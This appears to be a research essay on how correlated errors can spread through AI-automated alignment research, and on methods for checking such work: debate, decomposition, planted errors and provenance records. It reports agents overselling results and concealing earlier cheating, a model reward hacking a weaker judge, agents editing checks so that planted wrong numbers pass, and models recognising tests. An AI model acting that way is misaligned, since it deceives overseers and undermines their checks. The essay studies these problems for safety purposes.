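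A favourable result can make an assumption it shares with earlier results less believable. Suppose a model does well on one honesty test and then gets a perfect score on a second. If a perfect score is more likely from a model that recognises tests than from an honest one, assessors should become more suspicious of the first result too.

Belief networks help most with dependencies that somebody already suspects. Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody can derive a network automatically from a safety argument, because the argument doesn't contain the necessary relations. Someone has to think of them, and if nobody thinks of a shared assumption, the diagram will have no arrow for it and the software will treat the papers as independent. The probabilities are also hard to justify, and those in the software example were "plucked from the air". Bloomfield and Rushby value the exercise more for what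 it shows about the relations than for its exact numbers.

The task also grows quickly with the amount of evidence. Ten papers have 45 possible pairs and a thousand have 499,500, not counting larger groups. An agent could pick out a few key papers, but the assessment would then depend on its judgement about which ones mattered.

### Human scientists share biases too

Human scientists also make correlated errors. They don't share weights, but they learn from the same textbooks, use the same methods and review each other's papers. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, shared a mistaken belief in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues accept that the problem is not new and list shared human biases among its causes. They claim only that automated research adds further correlations and produces far more results to combine.

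Kohli has some evidence that people's errors are less alike than models' errors. Panels of human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models were worth. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli treated the annotators' majority view as the right answer. If most people shared a bias, their biased answer would count as correct. The annotators also judged short sentences, so the result is weak evidence of how often alignment researchers share mistakes.

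Even if people and models were equally prone to shared errors, they might not share the same ones. If *r* = 0.3, increasing a panel from 100 copies of a model to 200 raises its effective number of opinions by only about 0.04. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to the models' would raise it by 1. The panel gets this full benefit only if the assessors give that person about a quarter of the total weight. If they count the person as one vote out of 101, that vote will almost never change the result.

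## Whether undetected error is greatest where checking is weakest

Most known cases of error reinforcement, such as the missing contact list in the AI Village, were found because they were easy to check, so counting them can't show where most undetected errors are. The number of undetected errors in each kind of work depends on how many errors arise there and how many more each one causes before someone notices.

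### A model of reuse

A simple model with invented numbers can show how these two factors interact. Suppose agents reuse each false result *k* times, for example by designing a new study around it. Each reuse exposes the error with probability *d*, in which case the agent drops the result. Otherwise the agent produces a new false result that depends on the old one. On average, one false result therefore leads to

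*k*(1 − *d*)

new ones. Errors die out if this number is below 1, which means that *d* has to exceed 1 − 1/*k*. With three reuses per result, the threshold is about 67%.

Let *d* be 0.9 in a well-checked field and 0.1 in a poorly checked one. With *k* = 3, each error leads to 0.3 new errors in the first field and 2.7 in the second. Suppose agents do much more work in the well-checked field, so it starts with 50 false results and the other with 4.

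| Rounds of reuse | All false results, well checked | All false results, poorly checked | Never exposed, well checked | Never exposed, poorly checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 4 | 50 | 4 |
| 1 | 65 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| 2 | 70 | 44 | 5 | 40 |
| 3 | 71 | 123 | 1 | 111 |
| 5 | 71 | 909 | Fewer than 1 | 818 |

The poorly checked field has fewer false results than the well-checked field for the first two rounds, but more from the third. The last two columns count only errors that no agent has exposed, and by that count the poorly checked field has more from the second round. After three reuses, an error has a 99.9% chance of exposure in the well-checked field (1 − 0.1³) but only a 27% chance in the poorly checked field (1 − 0.9³).

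The ranking depends on the volume of work and on how deeply agents build on it. If they reused each result only once, errors would eventually stop spreading in both fields. The totals would level off at about 56 in the well-checked field and 40 in the poorly checked one, so the poorly checked field would never catch up in total errors. But 36 of its 40 errors would remain undetected, compared with about 6 of the 56. The poorly checked field can therefore lead in undetected errors with less work or shallower reuse than it would need to lead in total errors.

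Nobody has measured *d* for alignment research. Singh and Pawar's chain of financial agents gives some idea of how much it can vary. If each result were reused three times, the escape rates they estimated would give 0.7 new errors per error at the first handoff and 2.7 at the third. They planted the errors and ran the agents on an old model, so the figures may be quite different for current research agents.

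Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe a similar contest between spread and correction within a group of agents. In their model, a false claim starts to grow if

*βρ* > *δ*.

Here *β* is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from another agent's message, and *δ* is the chance that an agent gives it up in each round. The term *ρ* measures how closely the agents are connected, and equals *m* if every agent reads the messages of *m* others. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four ways of organising a group, *δ* was never above 2.5%, so agents rarely abandoned a false claim.

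### What the reuse model leaves out

In the model, every error is equally harmful. After one round, the totals are 65 errors in the better-checked field and about 15 in the poorly checked one, so the poorly checked field would do more harm if each of its errors were more than about 4.4 times as harmful. A false conclusion that an AI is not scheming seems likely to be that much more harmful than a bug in a plot. But a bug in evaluation code that every team uses could do more harm than a bad argument that nobody acts on.

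The model also assumes that an agent that finds an error tells nobody else. If every agent that had used the result withdrew its work as soon as one of them found the error, an error would spread only when all three missed it. In the poorly checked field, each error would then lead to 3 × 0.9³, or about 2.2, new ones. Errors would still multiply, but the threshold for *d* would fall from 67% to about 31%, so a fairly weak check could be enough to stop the growth.

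Copies of one model may all miss the same errors. This makes an error more likely to go undetected, though it does not change the average number of new errors. If three copies always catch or miss an error together, the chance that it goes undetected rises from 73% to 90% in the poorly checked field and from 0.1% to 10% in the well-checked field.

The model also leaves out errors that pass from one field to the other. No field could keep multiplying its errors by 2.7 for long, because agents have limited time and computing power. The 909 errors in the table show only how quickly a small number of errors can overtake a large one.

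### Comparing the same agents on different questions

The best test would give the same agents both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks and measure how false claims spread in each. No study seems to have done this. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave three open-weight models questions about common sense, facts and morality. In each group of three agents, up to three had read a false passage pointing to a wrong answer, but none had been told to deceive the others.

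Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a simple vote between three separate answers from the same model. The vote included as many agents that had read the passage as the debate did. If talking spreads the error, the debate should do worse than the vote. With one misinformed agent, debate was worse on the moral questions for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the agents settled the debate by voting. On the other questions, debate was not consistently worse, but it was never significantly better either.

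This is weak evidence that errors spread more easily when an answer depends on judgement, because the researchers graded all the questions against known answers and did not give agents a better way to check one type of question than another. The false passages also lowered a single agent's accuracy by 27 to 43 points on moral questions without any discussion, compared with 12 to 43 points across all the questions. Debate often helped, by up to 24 points, when two or all three agents had read the passage, so discussion does not always make a shared error worse.

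*Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026) also tests agents in several fields, all technical, including cybersecurity, networking and machine learning. It compares subjects rather than ways of checking the answers.

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from experience with long projects that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 carried out with little supervision. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that the models often oversold their work and failed to mention problems, mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard for a program to check. Agents that continued a project often didn't mention earlier cheating, probably in part because they believed the previous agent's write-up. Separate AI reviewers were sometimes fooled too, occasionally even when their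 instructions named the exact type of cheating to look for.

These are one person's impressions, from tasks chosen to push the models close to their limits. They also mix cheating with honest error, although the essay's author attributes much of the behaviour to motivated reasoning and confabulation rather than deliberate sabotage. The author gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on similar tasks, but thinks something like it will very likely persist where experts disagree and programs cannot help.

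Training agents not to oversell their work could make people trust them too much. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that people easily notice overselling because it occurs even on simple tasks. If developers trained it away, agents might try hard and seem trustworthy but still make innocent mistakes on hard alignment problems, producing solutions that look good to people and to the agents themselves. This is a conjecture about future models, but it describes a problem that better behaviour alone would not solve.

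### Pfau and Leike on errors of judgement

Pfau, an alignment researcher, argued for the central claim in a comment on Leike's *Alignment is not solved*. Pfau considers undetected errors of judgement a more serious obstacle to automated alignment than agents' research taste being too poor on average.

Pfau argues that science corrects itself because different research groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. A field staffed by copies of one model, or a few similar models, would lose much of this protection. Every part of research also requires judgement, so reviewers can't check only the parts that depend on it. Pfau also worries that agents' judgement will get worse. For now they can learn from human examples how to explain a proof or draw a clear plot. Once they work beyond what people have done, they will depend more on training that rewards whatever people prefer,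 which is a less reliable guide.

Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results while agents did more and more of the work. If people noticed the agents repeating an error, they could change the prompts to avoid it.

A shared error gives reviewers many chances to find it. Suppose the same error appears in 1,000 projects, and reviewers read 20 of them with a 10% chance of noticing the error each time. The chance that at least one review catches it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and developers can then look for the error in the other 980 projects. If every project contained a different error, the same 20 reviews would find only about two. But the 88% assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If they share a bias that hides the error, 20 reviews may be little more likely to find it than one.

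The reply also depends on people having time to check the work. Lermen (2026) estimates in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) a day. A thousand full-time researchers could read about 100 million words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. This comparison overstates the problem for Leike's proposal, since people would not need to read every working note. But someone has to choose the important results and summarise the rest, and agents would have to do most of that because there is so much output. Errors can also start in details that seem unimportant, such as a file name that reveals a test to the model.

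When Pfau pointed out that judgement runs through everything, Leike answered that most of these decisions probably don't matter much. That is plausible, but it helps reviewers only if they can tell which ones matter. Suppose a project involves 200 judgement calls, only two of which affect the conclusion, and an agent gets 10% of its calls wrong. The agent has a 19% chance of getting at least one of those two wrong. A reviewer who checks 20 calls at random has an 81% chance of checking neither.

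Reviewers can do better than choose at random. In the earlier red-teaming example, agents could rerun the analysis with several graders and report which choices changed the result, but only for choices that someone had identified. If everyone assumed that deception means making false statements, nobody would rerun the analysis with a broader definition. Leike accepted in the same reply that getting better performance on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points.

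Leike argued that agents do not need judgement far beyond human ability to do human-level alignment research. Developers could collect training data from alignment researchers, and the resulting automated researcher could work out how to go further. This might work well for routine judgements, but it is less convincing for choosing research directions, since the researchers in TASTE preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Where researchers agree but share a bias, agents trained on their decisions would probably learn it too.

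Leike's essay aims for a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves, so Leike may still accept an agent with the same faults as a human researcher. But a thousand copies of that agent would be less varied than a thousand researchers. Learning from human data could therefore address Pfau's worry about falling quality without reducing correlated errors.

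Pfau replied that agents might instead become too good in ways that people cannot follow. Experienced researchers develop a sense, hard to put into words, of which ideas are worth pursuing. Agents that produce many papers' worth of work in a week could develop such a sense much faster. Developers would then have to either let the agents use it to steer the research, without understanding it themselves, or give up some of the productivity they wanted from automation. Learning from human researchers, as Leike proposed, would still be a good starting point, but the lessons might not describe the agents' judgement for long.

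### If judgement is a small part of the work

Leike also found it reassuring that researchers spend little of their time on decisions of taste, but the time a decision takes is a poor measure of its influence. People might choose a project in an afternoon and have agents work on it for months. In the reuse model, the poorly checked field starts with only 4 of the 54 errors but has most of the errors after three rounds.

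The part that nobody can check may also be smaller than it looks. A commenter who works on verifying robots and other physical AI systems argued, in response to the summary by Bowkis and colleagues, that engineers know how to turn some broad judgements into measurements. To judge whether a system behaves acceptably in general, they list the situations that matter, measure how many they have tested, and keep searching for missing ones. Once they find a failure, they can often turn it into an ordinary test. The commenter suggested that what remains uncheckable is concentrated in cases where measuring a system changes how it behaves.

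This would greatly narrow the problem, but what remains may be important. Lermen cites tests of Claude Mythos Preview in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, although its output mentioned this in only about 1%. Suppressing this recognition made misaligned behaviour modestly more common. Leike's essay is more reassuring about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed training data that had made the model much more likely to recognise tests, and the final version was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Leike's best guess was that test recognition had a fairly minor effect on the measured improvement in alignment.

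The commenter also accepted that better coverage does nothing about correlated evidence and cannot show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment.

Another reader thought Bowkis and colleagues had criticised too modest a version of the plan. Many people hope agents will build a whole theory of alignment, with new concepts and a formal language, rather than just assess one model after another. Such a theory could provide checks that people lack today, as physics did for claims about light. But until the theory exists, much of the work would be conceptual, and later results would depend heavily on early ones. In the reuse model, that means a low *d* and a high *k*.

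### If people already distrust agents' work

Researchers may discount papers written by agents. A commenter on the summary by Bowkis and colleagues expected people to know that some AI-generated research was bad, but not exactly which, and so to give all of it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, the main harm from undetected errors would be lost productivity rather than false confidence.

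This is a serious objection, and distrust seems to help agents too. When Becker and colleagues added a one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable, groups that voted recovered up to 18 points of accuracy. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true. An agent can therefore benefit from caution even when it doesn't know which claims are false.

But a fixed discount does not protect against many papers with the same flaw. Suppose a developer counts every ten AI papers as one. A hundred papers like those in the earlier ten-paper example would then still seem to favour safety by about 9,500 to 1, even if they all shared one assumption and the correct figure was only 10 to 1. The developer has to discount the papers as a group, which requires knowing or suspecting what they share.

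The commenter also pointed out that people who discount the evidence will stay close to their earlier beliefs. Whether this is safe depends on those beliefs and on what happens if nothing changes them. A developer that requires strong evidence before deployment would hold the model back, but one that already considered the model safe might discount an agent's warning and deploy it.

Someone who replied to the comment agreed that deciding how much to trust agents' research was probably a core issue, and had tried to build software to help. The software showed each project's hypothesis, a script for reproducing the work, and any data or assumptions shared by several projects. Its developer had not yet found a version useful enough to replace an ordinary way of working with agents.

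### When people trust a check too much

Good checks can make people and agents careless. Lermen notes that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process after its first few results are correct, which researchers have also documented in other kinds of automation. Agents may do something similar when they see the word "verified" or, as in Vaid's experiments, "accepted".

In the reuse model, this could make the well-checked field the worse of the two. Suppose its check still catches 90% of errors, but agents run it on only one reuse in three and otherwise assume someone else has. Then *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and each error leads to 2.1 new ones. The original 50 errors grow to about 839 after three rounds, compared with 123 in the poorly checked field. To stop errors from growing, agents would need to run this check on more than 74% of reuses.

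A sound calculation can also draw attention away from a bad assumption. One reader of the summary by Bowkis and colleagues gave the example of the Gaussian copula, a formula that analysts used to price bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The mathematics was straightforward, but the analysts had estimated the correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen. Each model was reasonable for that period, but together the models were badly wrong once conditions changed. The work looked rigorous, but the error was in the part that was hardest to check.

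It may be easier to find where checking is weak by looking at individual research steps than at whole fields. An interpretability project can contain a well-tested program and an untested assumption about what the program's output means, and a conceptual paper can contain a simple miscalculation.

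## Supplying checks where none is cheap

No test suite can check an assumption about what a program's output means. Developers could train agents on people's ratings of such assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that on hard-to-supervise tasks the agents would also learn the raters' mistakes. Researchers have proposed several ways around this problem but have mostly tested them on questions with known answers.

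### Training on easier tasks

One option is to train an agent on tasks that people can grade and hope its ability carries over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues call the task people care about the true task, and the easier stand-in a training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Researchers can easily grade these predictions by running the tests.

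An agent that predicts these results well may have learned a lot about what makes models lie, which should help it design new experiments. But it may have learned only how models behave in those tests. If models recognise the tests and behave well in them, an agent could predict every result correctly and still know little about how models behave elsewhere.

To find out whether the ability has carried over, researchers would have to judge whether the agent's new experiments really reveal dishonesty. If they could do that reliably, they could train the agent on the true task and wouldn't need the proxy. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith suggests an indirect test in which researchers train agents on easy tasks, see how well they do on harder ones that people can still grade, and use the results to predict performance on tasks that nobody can grade. The prediction assumes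 that nothing important changes at the point where human judgement becomes unreliable.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) frames the problem mathematically as how many proxies from a family a learner must see before it does well on the rest. Each proxy has its own examples, measure of error and limit on acceptable error. Any guarantee depends on assumptions about how the proxies represent the real objective and how the seen proxies relate to the unseen ones. Training on more honesty tests therefore helps only if the missing tests resemble the existing ones in the ways those assumptions require.

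### How far checkable training carries over

Some people hope that training agents on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will improve their judgement in general. Bowkis and colleagues think that people's ability to judge writing has let developers train models on it more directly, and that this explains models' good writing better than a general improvement in judgement would.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured this kind of transfer in small models. They trained several copies of a model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. One copy was rewarded for each correct final answer to a mathematics problem. Another was rewarded for its replies to open-ended chat requests, as scored by a reward model trained on human preferences.

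| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved chat less than chat training did, with less than half the gain on AlpacaEval and about 70% of the gain on Arena-Hard. An existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts scored about the same on chat as the copy trained on mathematics, so more training of this kind may not close the gap. Chat training, however, improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did.

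*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in other work, where the reasoning that models learn from checkable rewards helps much less with general questions than with questions whose answers can be checked.

These results are a reason not to expect good judgement to follow automatically from mathematical skill. They are less useful for deciding what to do instead. The reward model worked for chat because people can usually tell a helpful reply from a poor one, but nobody can judge as reliably whether an experiment reveals scheming.

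Predicting the results of experiments is closer to research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair had worked better. With a tool for looking up papers, it chose correctly in 77% of the test pairs. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that lessons from real experiments helped models predict the results of new ones, even in a different research setting. When the predictions determined which experiments to run, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with lessons from the same setting and 11.6% larger with lessons from other settings.

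This is the most encouraging evidence of transfer, because choosing experiments takes some judgement. But all these experiments produced a score, and an agent that is good at predicting which of two jailbreaks will work better may still misjudge what resistance to jailbreaks shows about scheming.

### Breaking a safety claim into parts

Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. One such method is decomposition, which splits a hard question into easier ones. Suppose an agent reports an experiment on a model organism and concludes that the next model will not deceive its users. A reviewer could split the claim like this:

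| Part of the claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The code counted false statements correctly | Tests |
| The fall in false statements was not luck | Repeated runs |
| The model organism did not simply recognise the experiment | Partly by varying the experiment |
| The model organism resembles the next model in the ways that matter | Mostly judgement |
| The result also holds for long tasks with more at stake | Trials where they are safe, otherwise judgement |

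The reviewer can now hand the code to a program and spend time on the last three rows. But someone still has to judge how much the model organism reveals about the next model. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often the parts are easier to judge in alignment research.

The reviewer then has to combine the probabilities for the parts into one for the whole claim. This is harder than judging a deduction, where one false step is enough to reject the claim. Suppose the reviewer is 90% confident in each of the last three rows. If the doubts are unrelated, all three parts hold with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. If a single problem would make all three fail together, the probability is 90%.

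Assuming independence is therefore too cautious in this case. It was far too optimistic in the earlier example of ten papers that shared an assumption, because each paper was supposed to support the conclusion on its own. A real assessment will contain both structures, so no simple correction will always make it safer.

### Using debate to find the weak part

In debate, one AI system argues for an answer, another argues against it or for a different one, and a person or a weaker model judges. The judge doesn't have to check the whole argument if the second system can show that a part the argument depends on is wrong.

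A safety claim made by humans can show how this might work. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case for the claim that a model lacks the ability to scheme successfully. The case assumed that the company would oversee its AI systems at least as well as it oversees its employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues in a counter-case that the company asserted this premise without demonstrating it, and that ordinary oversight had failed to prevent severe harm elsewhere, as in the CrowdStrike outage. A judge could quickly see what evidence the company had offered for the premise, but would need more judgement to decide how likely the premise is to be true and how much the conclusion depends on it.

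Debate has more trouble with correlated evidence. If ten papers each state their own uncertainty correctly, the critic can't point to an error in any one of them, because the mistake lies in how someone combined them. The critic could object that the papers share an assumption, but the judge would then have to estimate how much this weakens the evidence. If the critic takes the same assumption for granted, it won't raise the objection.

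### What experiments on debate have found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, using questions about little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). In the basic version, people chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when people instead talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one of the answers.

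Guessing would have scored 50%, so people were still wrong fairly often after the debate, though it seems to have corrected some false beliefs. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could have been due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a debate, those in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than those in a wrong minority adopted it. The opposite happened in more varied panels, which is some evidence for using different models as reviewers.

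In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, where the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check.

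In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answer much less often after receiving the critique. The critique had partly replaced the check, as can happen when agents read one another's notes. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pair, so a single independent critique might be enough. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues did not test fuzzy questions.

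Debate can also help during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The model learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards. The critic was more useful for keeping accuracy near its peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

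But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting objections to 150 words. That may be enough to point out a wrong step in a calculation, but it leaves very little room to explain why a model organism is a poor guide to the next model.

### Tests with known answers

To test whether these methods work on fuzzy research, researchers need fuzzy questions that someone can answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects that people finished after a model's training cutoff. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from halfway through such a project and compare what the agents do next with what the original team did. Researchers could also give people with no experience in the field different kinds of AI help and see which kind leads them to the right result.

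Another source of checks is questions that experts can settle but the reviewers being tested can't. Carlsmith imagines physicists who don't know string theory using an AI to reproduce a recent string theory result that the AI has never seen. String theorists know the answer, so they can tell whether the oversight method worked. For forecasting, researchers could build a simulated civilisation, ask agents to predict its future, and then run the simulation to check the predictions.

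These tests are much better than asking reviewers whether an AI's work looks convincing. However, finished projects overrepresent research that reaches a clear answer, since people are more likely to finish and publish it. The experts might also be wrong. Passing shows that a method can help non-experts reach the experts' answer, but developers would still have to assume that it works on questions the experts cannot settle.

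### Planting errors

Researchers can also plant errors in papers and count how many reviewers find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. A first attempt was too easy for the models, so Litvak made some of the errors by deleting important information. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, and a commercial reviewing tool found the fewest, 30.

Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors. Combining the findings of different general-purpose models raised the total to 91, and adding two commercial tools raised it to 93. Reviewers with different weaknesses therefore helped much more than extra copies of one reviewer. But a combined list also contains every reviewer's false alarms, which Litvak didn't count. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments to find 66 planted errors, though some of the other comments may have identified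 real problems in the original papers.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no reviewer asked whether the researchers had left any out. This is a bad sign for safety assessments, where the most important problem may be an experiment that nobody mentions.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve reviewing systems, including their own, Skepthical, which looks up cited papers and runs calculations. Skepthical found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 61% for the next best system. It also found 47% of the false descriptions of cited papers, while no other system found more than 27%.

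In machine learning, by contrast, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81% of all the errors and Skepthical found 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. Looking up citations gave no advantage there, perhaps because the papers were already in the models' training data. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%. But Zubeldia and colleagues planted only objective errors in specific places, so the results don't measure how well the systems would detect a poor interpretation.

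*ScientistCrew* (2026) describes planted errors that are closer to the problem in alignment. One edit changed a result from "not significant at 20% noise" to significant at every noise level, and another extended a finding from one dataset to two. A reviewer can catch these errors by comparing the claims with the results. A paper that reports its honesty test correctly and then calls the model honest would be harder to catch.

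Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger exercise, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team looks for them with AI help. The errors could include hidden dependencies between papers. For example, the first team could delete every mention that five studies used the same test questions, then see whether the second team counts them as five independent results.

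Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find a share *c* of the planted errors and *F* real errors, the estimated number of real errors is

*F*/*c*.

If reviewers catch 71% of the planted errors (*c* = 0.71) and find 50 real ones (*F* = 50), there would be about 70 real errors, with 20 still hidden. This assumes the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. If reviewers find only 20% of the real errors, there would be 250, with 200 still hidden. Litvak suggests making a separate estimate for each type of error, but this fails for a type that nobody can find, because *F* and *c* are both zero.

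### Making research easier to check

Researchers could also have agents replicate important results many times, as Leike suggests in *Alignment is not solved*, to show how much of a result could be luck. Sherburn reran 24 AI experiments nine times each, changing only the random starting conditions, and used the variation to estimate how far off even a perfect forecaster's predictions would be. An agent that reruns its own experiments this way can tell whether a two-point improvement is larger than the variation expected from chance.

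Repeating an experiment with the same design does not remove a flaw in that design. Suppose an experiment has a 5% chance of producing a false finding by luck and another 5% chance of producing one because its design is flawed. The chance of luck producing the false finding three times in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, but a flawed design would produce it every time. It would be better to give only the question to a new group of agents, preferably running on a different model, and let them design their own experiment.

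#### Turning concepts into predictions

Some conceptual claims become easier to check when an agent turns them into predictions. In an earlier example, an agent claimed that training had made a model value honesty, when the model had only learned to avoid certain phrases. A critic who suspected this could predict that the model would still mislead people with a badly drawn chart. The agent and the critic can each write down what they expect before running the test. Testing predictions does not help when both explanations predict the same result, or when the system is too dangerous to test.

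When a claim doesn't lead to a test, agents can look for counterexamples. *The Counterexample Game* (2026) had models define a concept, then repeatedly find a case that the definition got wrong and revise it. People and models agreed fairly well on which counterexamples were good. But many rounds of revision made the definitions longer and not necessarily better, so a definition of "scheming" that had survived a hundred rounds might have gained exceptions without becoming more accurate.

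#### Recording where claims came from

A provenance record keeps a claim's source with it for later agents to see. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a system that tags numbers in a paper with instructions for recomputing them. A record like this would have helped with the wrong totals that Failure-First's agents marked as verified.

Agents can damage these records too. To test the system, its developers planted wrong numbers in papers and classified how the writing agents handled them. An agent could correct the number, delete it, leave it in place, or "launder" it by keeping it and changing the instructions so that the check passed. Agents that had not received the system's rules often dropped the tags while rewriting.

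One precaution is to settle the plan before anyone knows the results. For *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), AI agents wrote detailed plans for each stage of the research. The human author reviewed each plan and locked it with a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. The hash can't show whether the plan was good. Similarly, a provenance record can show that a 1% lie rate came from 5 lies in 500 answers, but not that the model is honest.

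#### Condensing a large literature

Bowkis and colleagues also propose compactification, which condenses a large body of research into a few new studies. One agent writes the new studies, and a second agent reads only those and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The accuracy of its predictions measures how good the condensation is. People would then have far fewer papers to check and far fewer possible dependencies between them.

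Nobody seems to have tested this yet. One weakness is that the score rewards agreement with the original papers, even when they are wrong. If a thousand papers share a mistaken assumption, a condensation that preserves the mistake will predict their conclusions better than one that corrects it. People would still have to find the mistake, though it might be easier to notice in five papers than in a thousand.

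### Automating empirical research first

Many of these ideas need a lot of experiments, which agents are already fairly good at running. Carlsmith builds on this in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, which proposes automating the work in stages. Developers would first automate empirical alignment research, where experiments expose many of the mistakes. Agents would then test and improve ways of judging conceptual research. For example, they could compare hundreds of forms of debate or study how training on one task affects performance on another. Finally, developers would use the best methods to automate conceptual research.

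The plan does not require that skill at experiments make agents good at philosophy. Carlsmith compares the plan to building an AI that can do physics, which might not require its developers to do much physics themselves.

One objection is that the plan needs conceptual judgement from the start. Someone has to decide which test questions resemble real disputes about alignment, and whether a method that works for string theory will work for a safety assessment. Carlsmith accepts part of this. Developers need a safety case before they can trust the first automated researchers, and combining its evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is partly a conceptual task. But Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

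That seems reasonable for early agents, if people can still follow their work and the assessment relies on a manageable number of experiments. It becomes less reasonable if developers use the agents to produce far more evidence before they have better ways to combine it. The sequence therefore works best if developers use much of the extra research capacity to improve methods for checking work, even when it could produce more alignment results.

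### Clymer's conditions for handing over

At some point, people may stop being a meaningful check on the research. Clymer (2025), in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, argues that handing over is safer than continuing to rely on human oversight if two conditions hold:

- **Capability:** the agents are better than the people they replace at everything that matters for the work they take over.
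- **Trust:** the agents are at least as trustworthy as those people, and will remain so until they have finished the work.

Developers could test the agents' capability by using them for several months and trying hard to make them fail. They could also remove a year of AI safety research from a model's training data and see whether the model can rediscover the results. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify, mainly because agents might be hiding bad intentions.

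For honest errors, though, capability may be just as hard to verify. Agents could be sincere and still share a mistaken theory of how models behave. They would also have to be better than people at judging evidence, the ability researchers find hardest to measure. Rediscovering past results would be good evidence of research skill, but weaker evidence that the agents can tell when a safety assessment is wrong.

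One of Clymer's arguments for trusting agents relies on people reading samples of their work. A reviewer might ask whether the agents considered some objection, and an agent would point to where they did. Clymer notes that this requires research with clearly stated assumptions and pieces that people can check separately. An unstated assumption could underlie every sample without any reviewer noticing.

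In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of plans to have AI solve alignment, asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI to do it. If judges keep giving prizes to essays that share their mistakes, training on their decisions will not produce an AI that corrects those mistakes.

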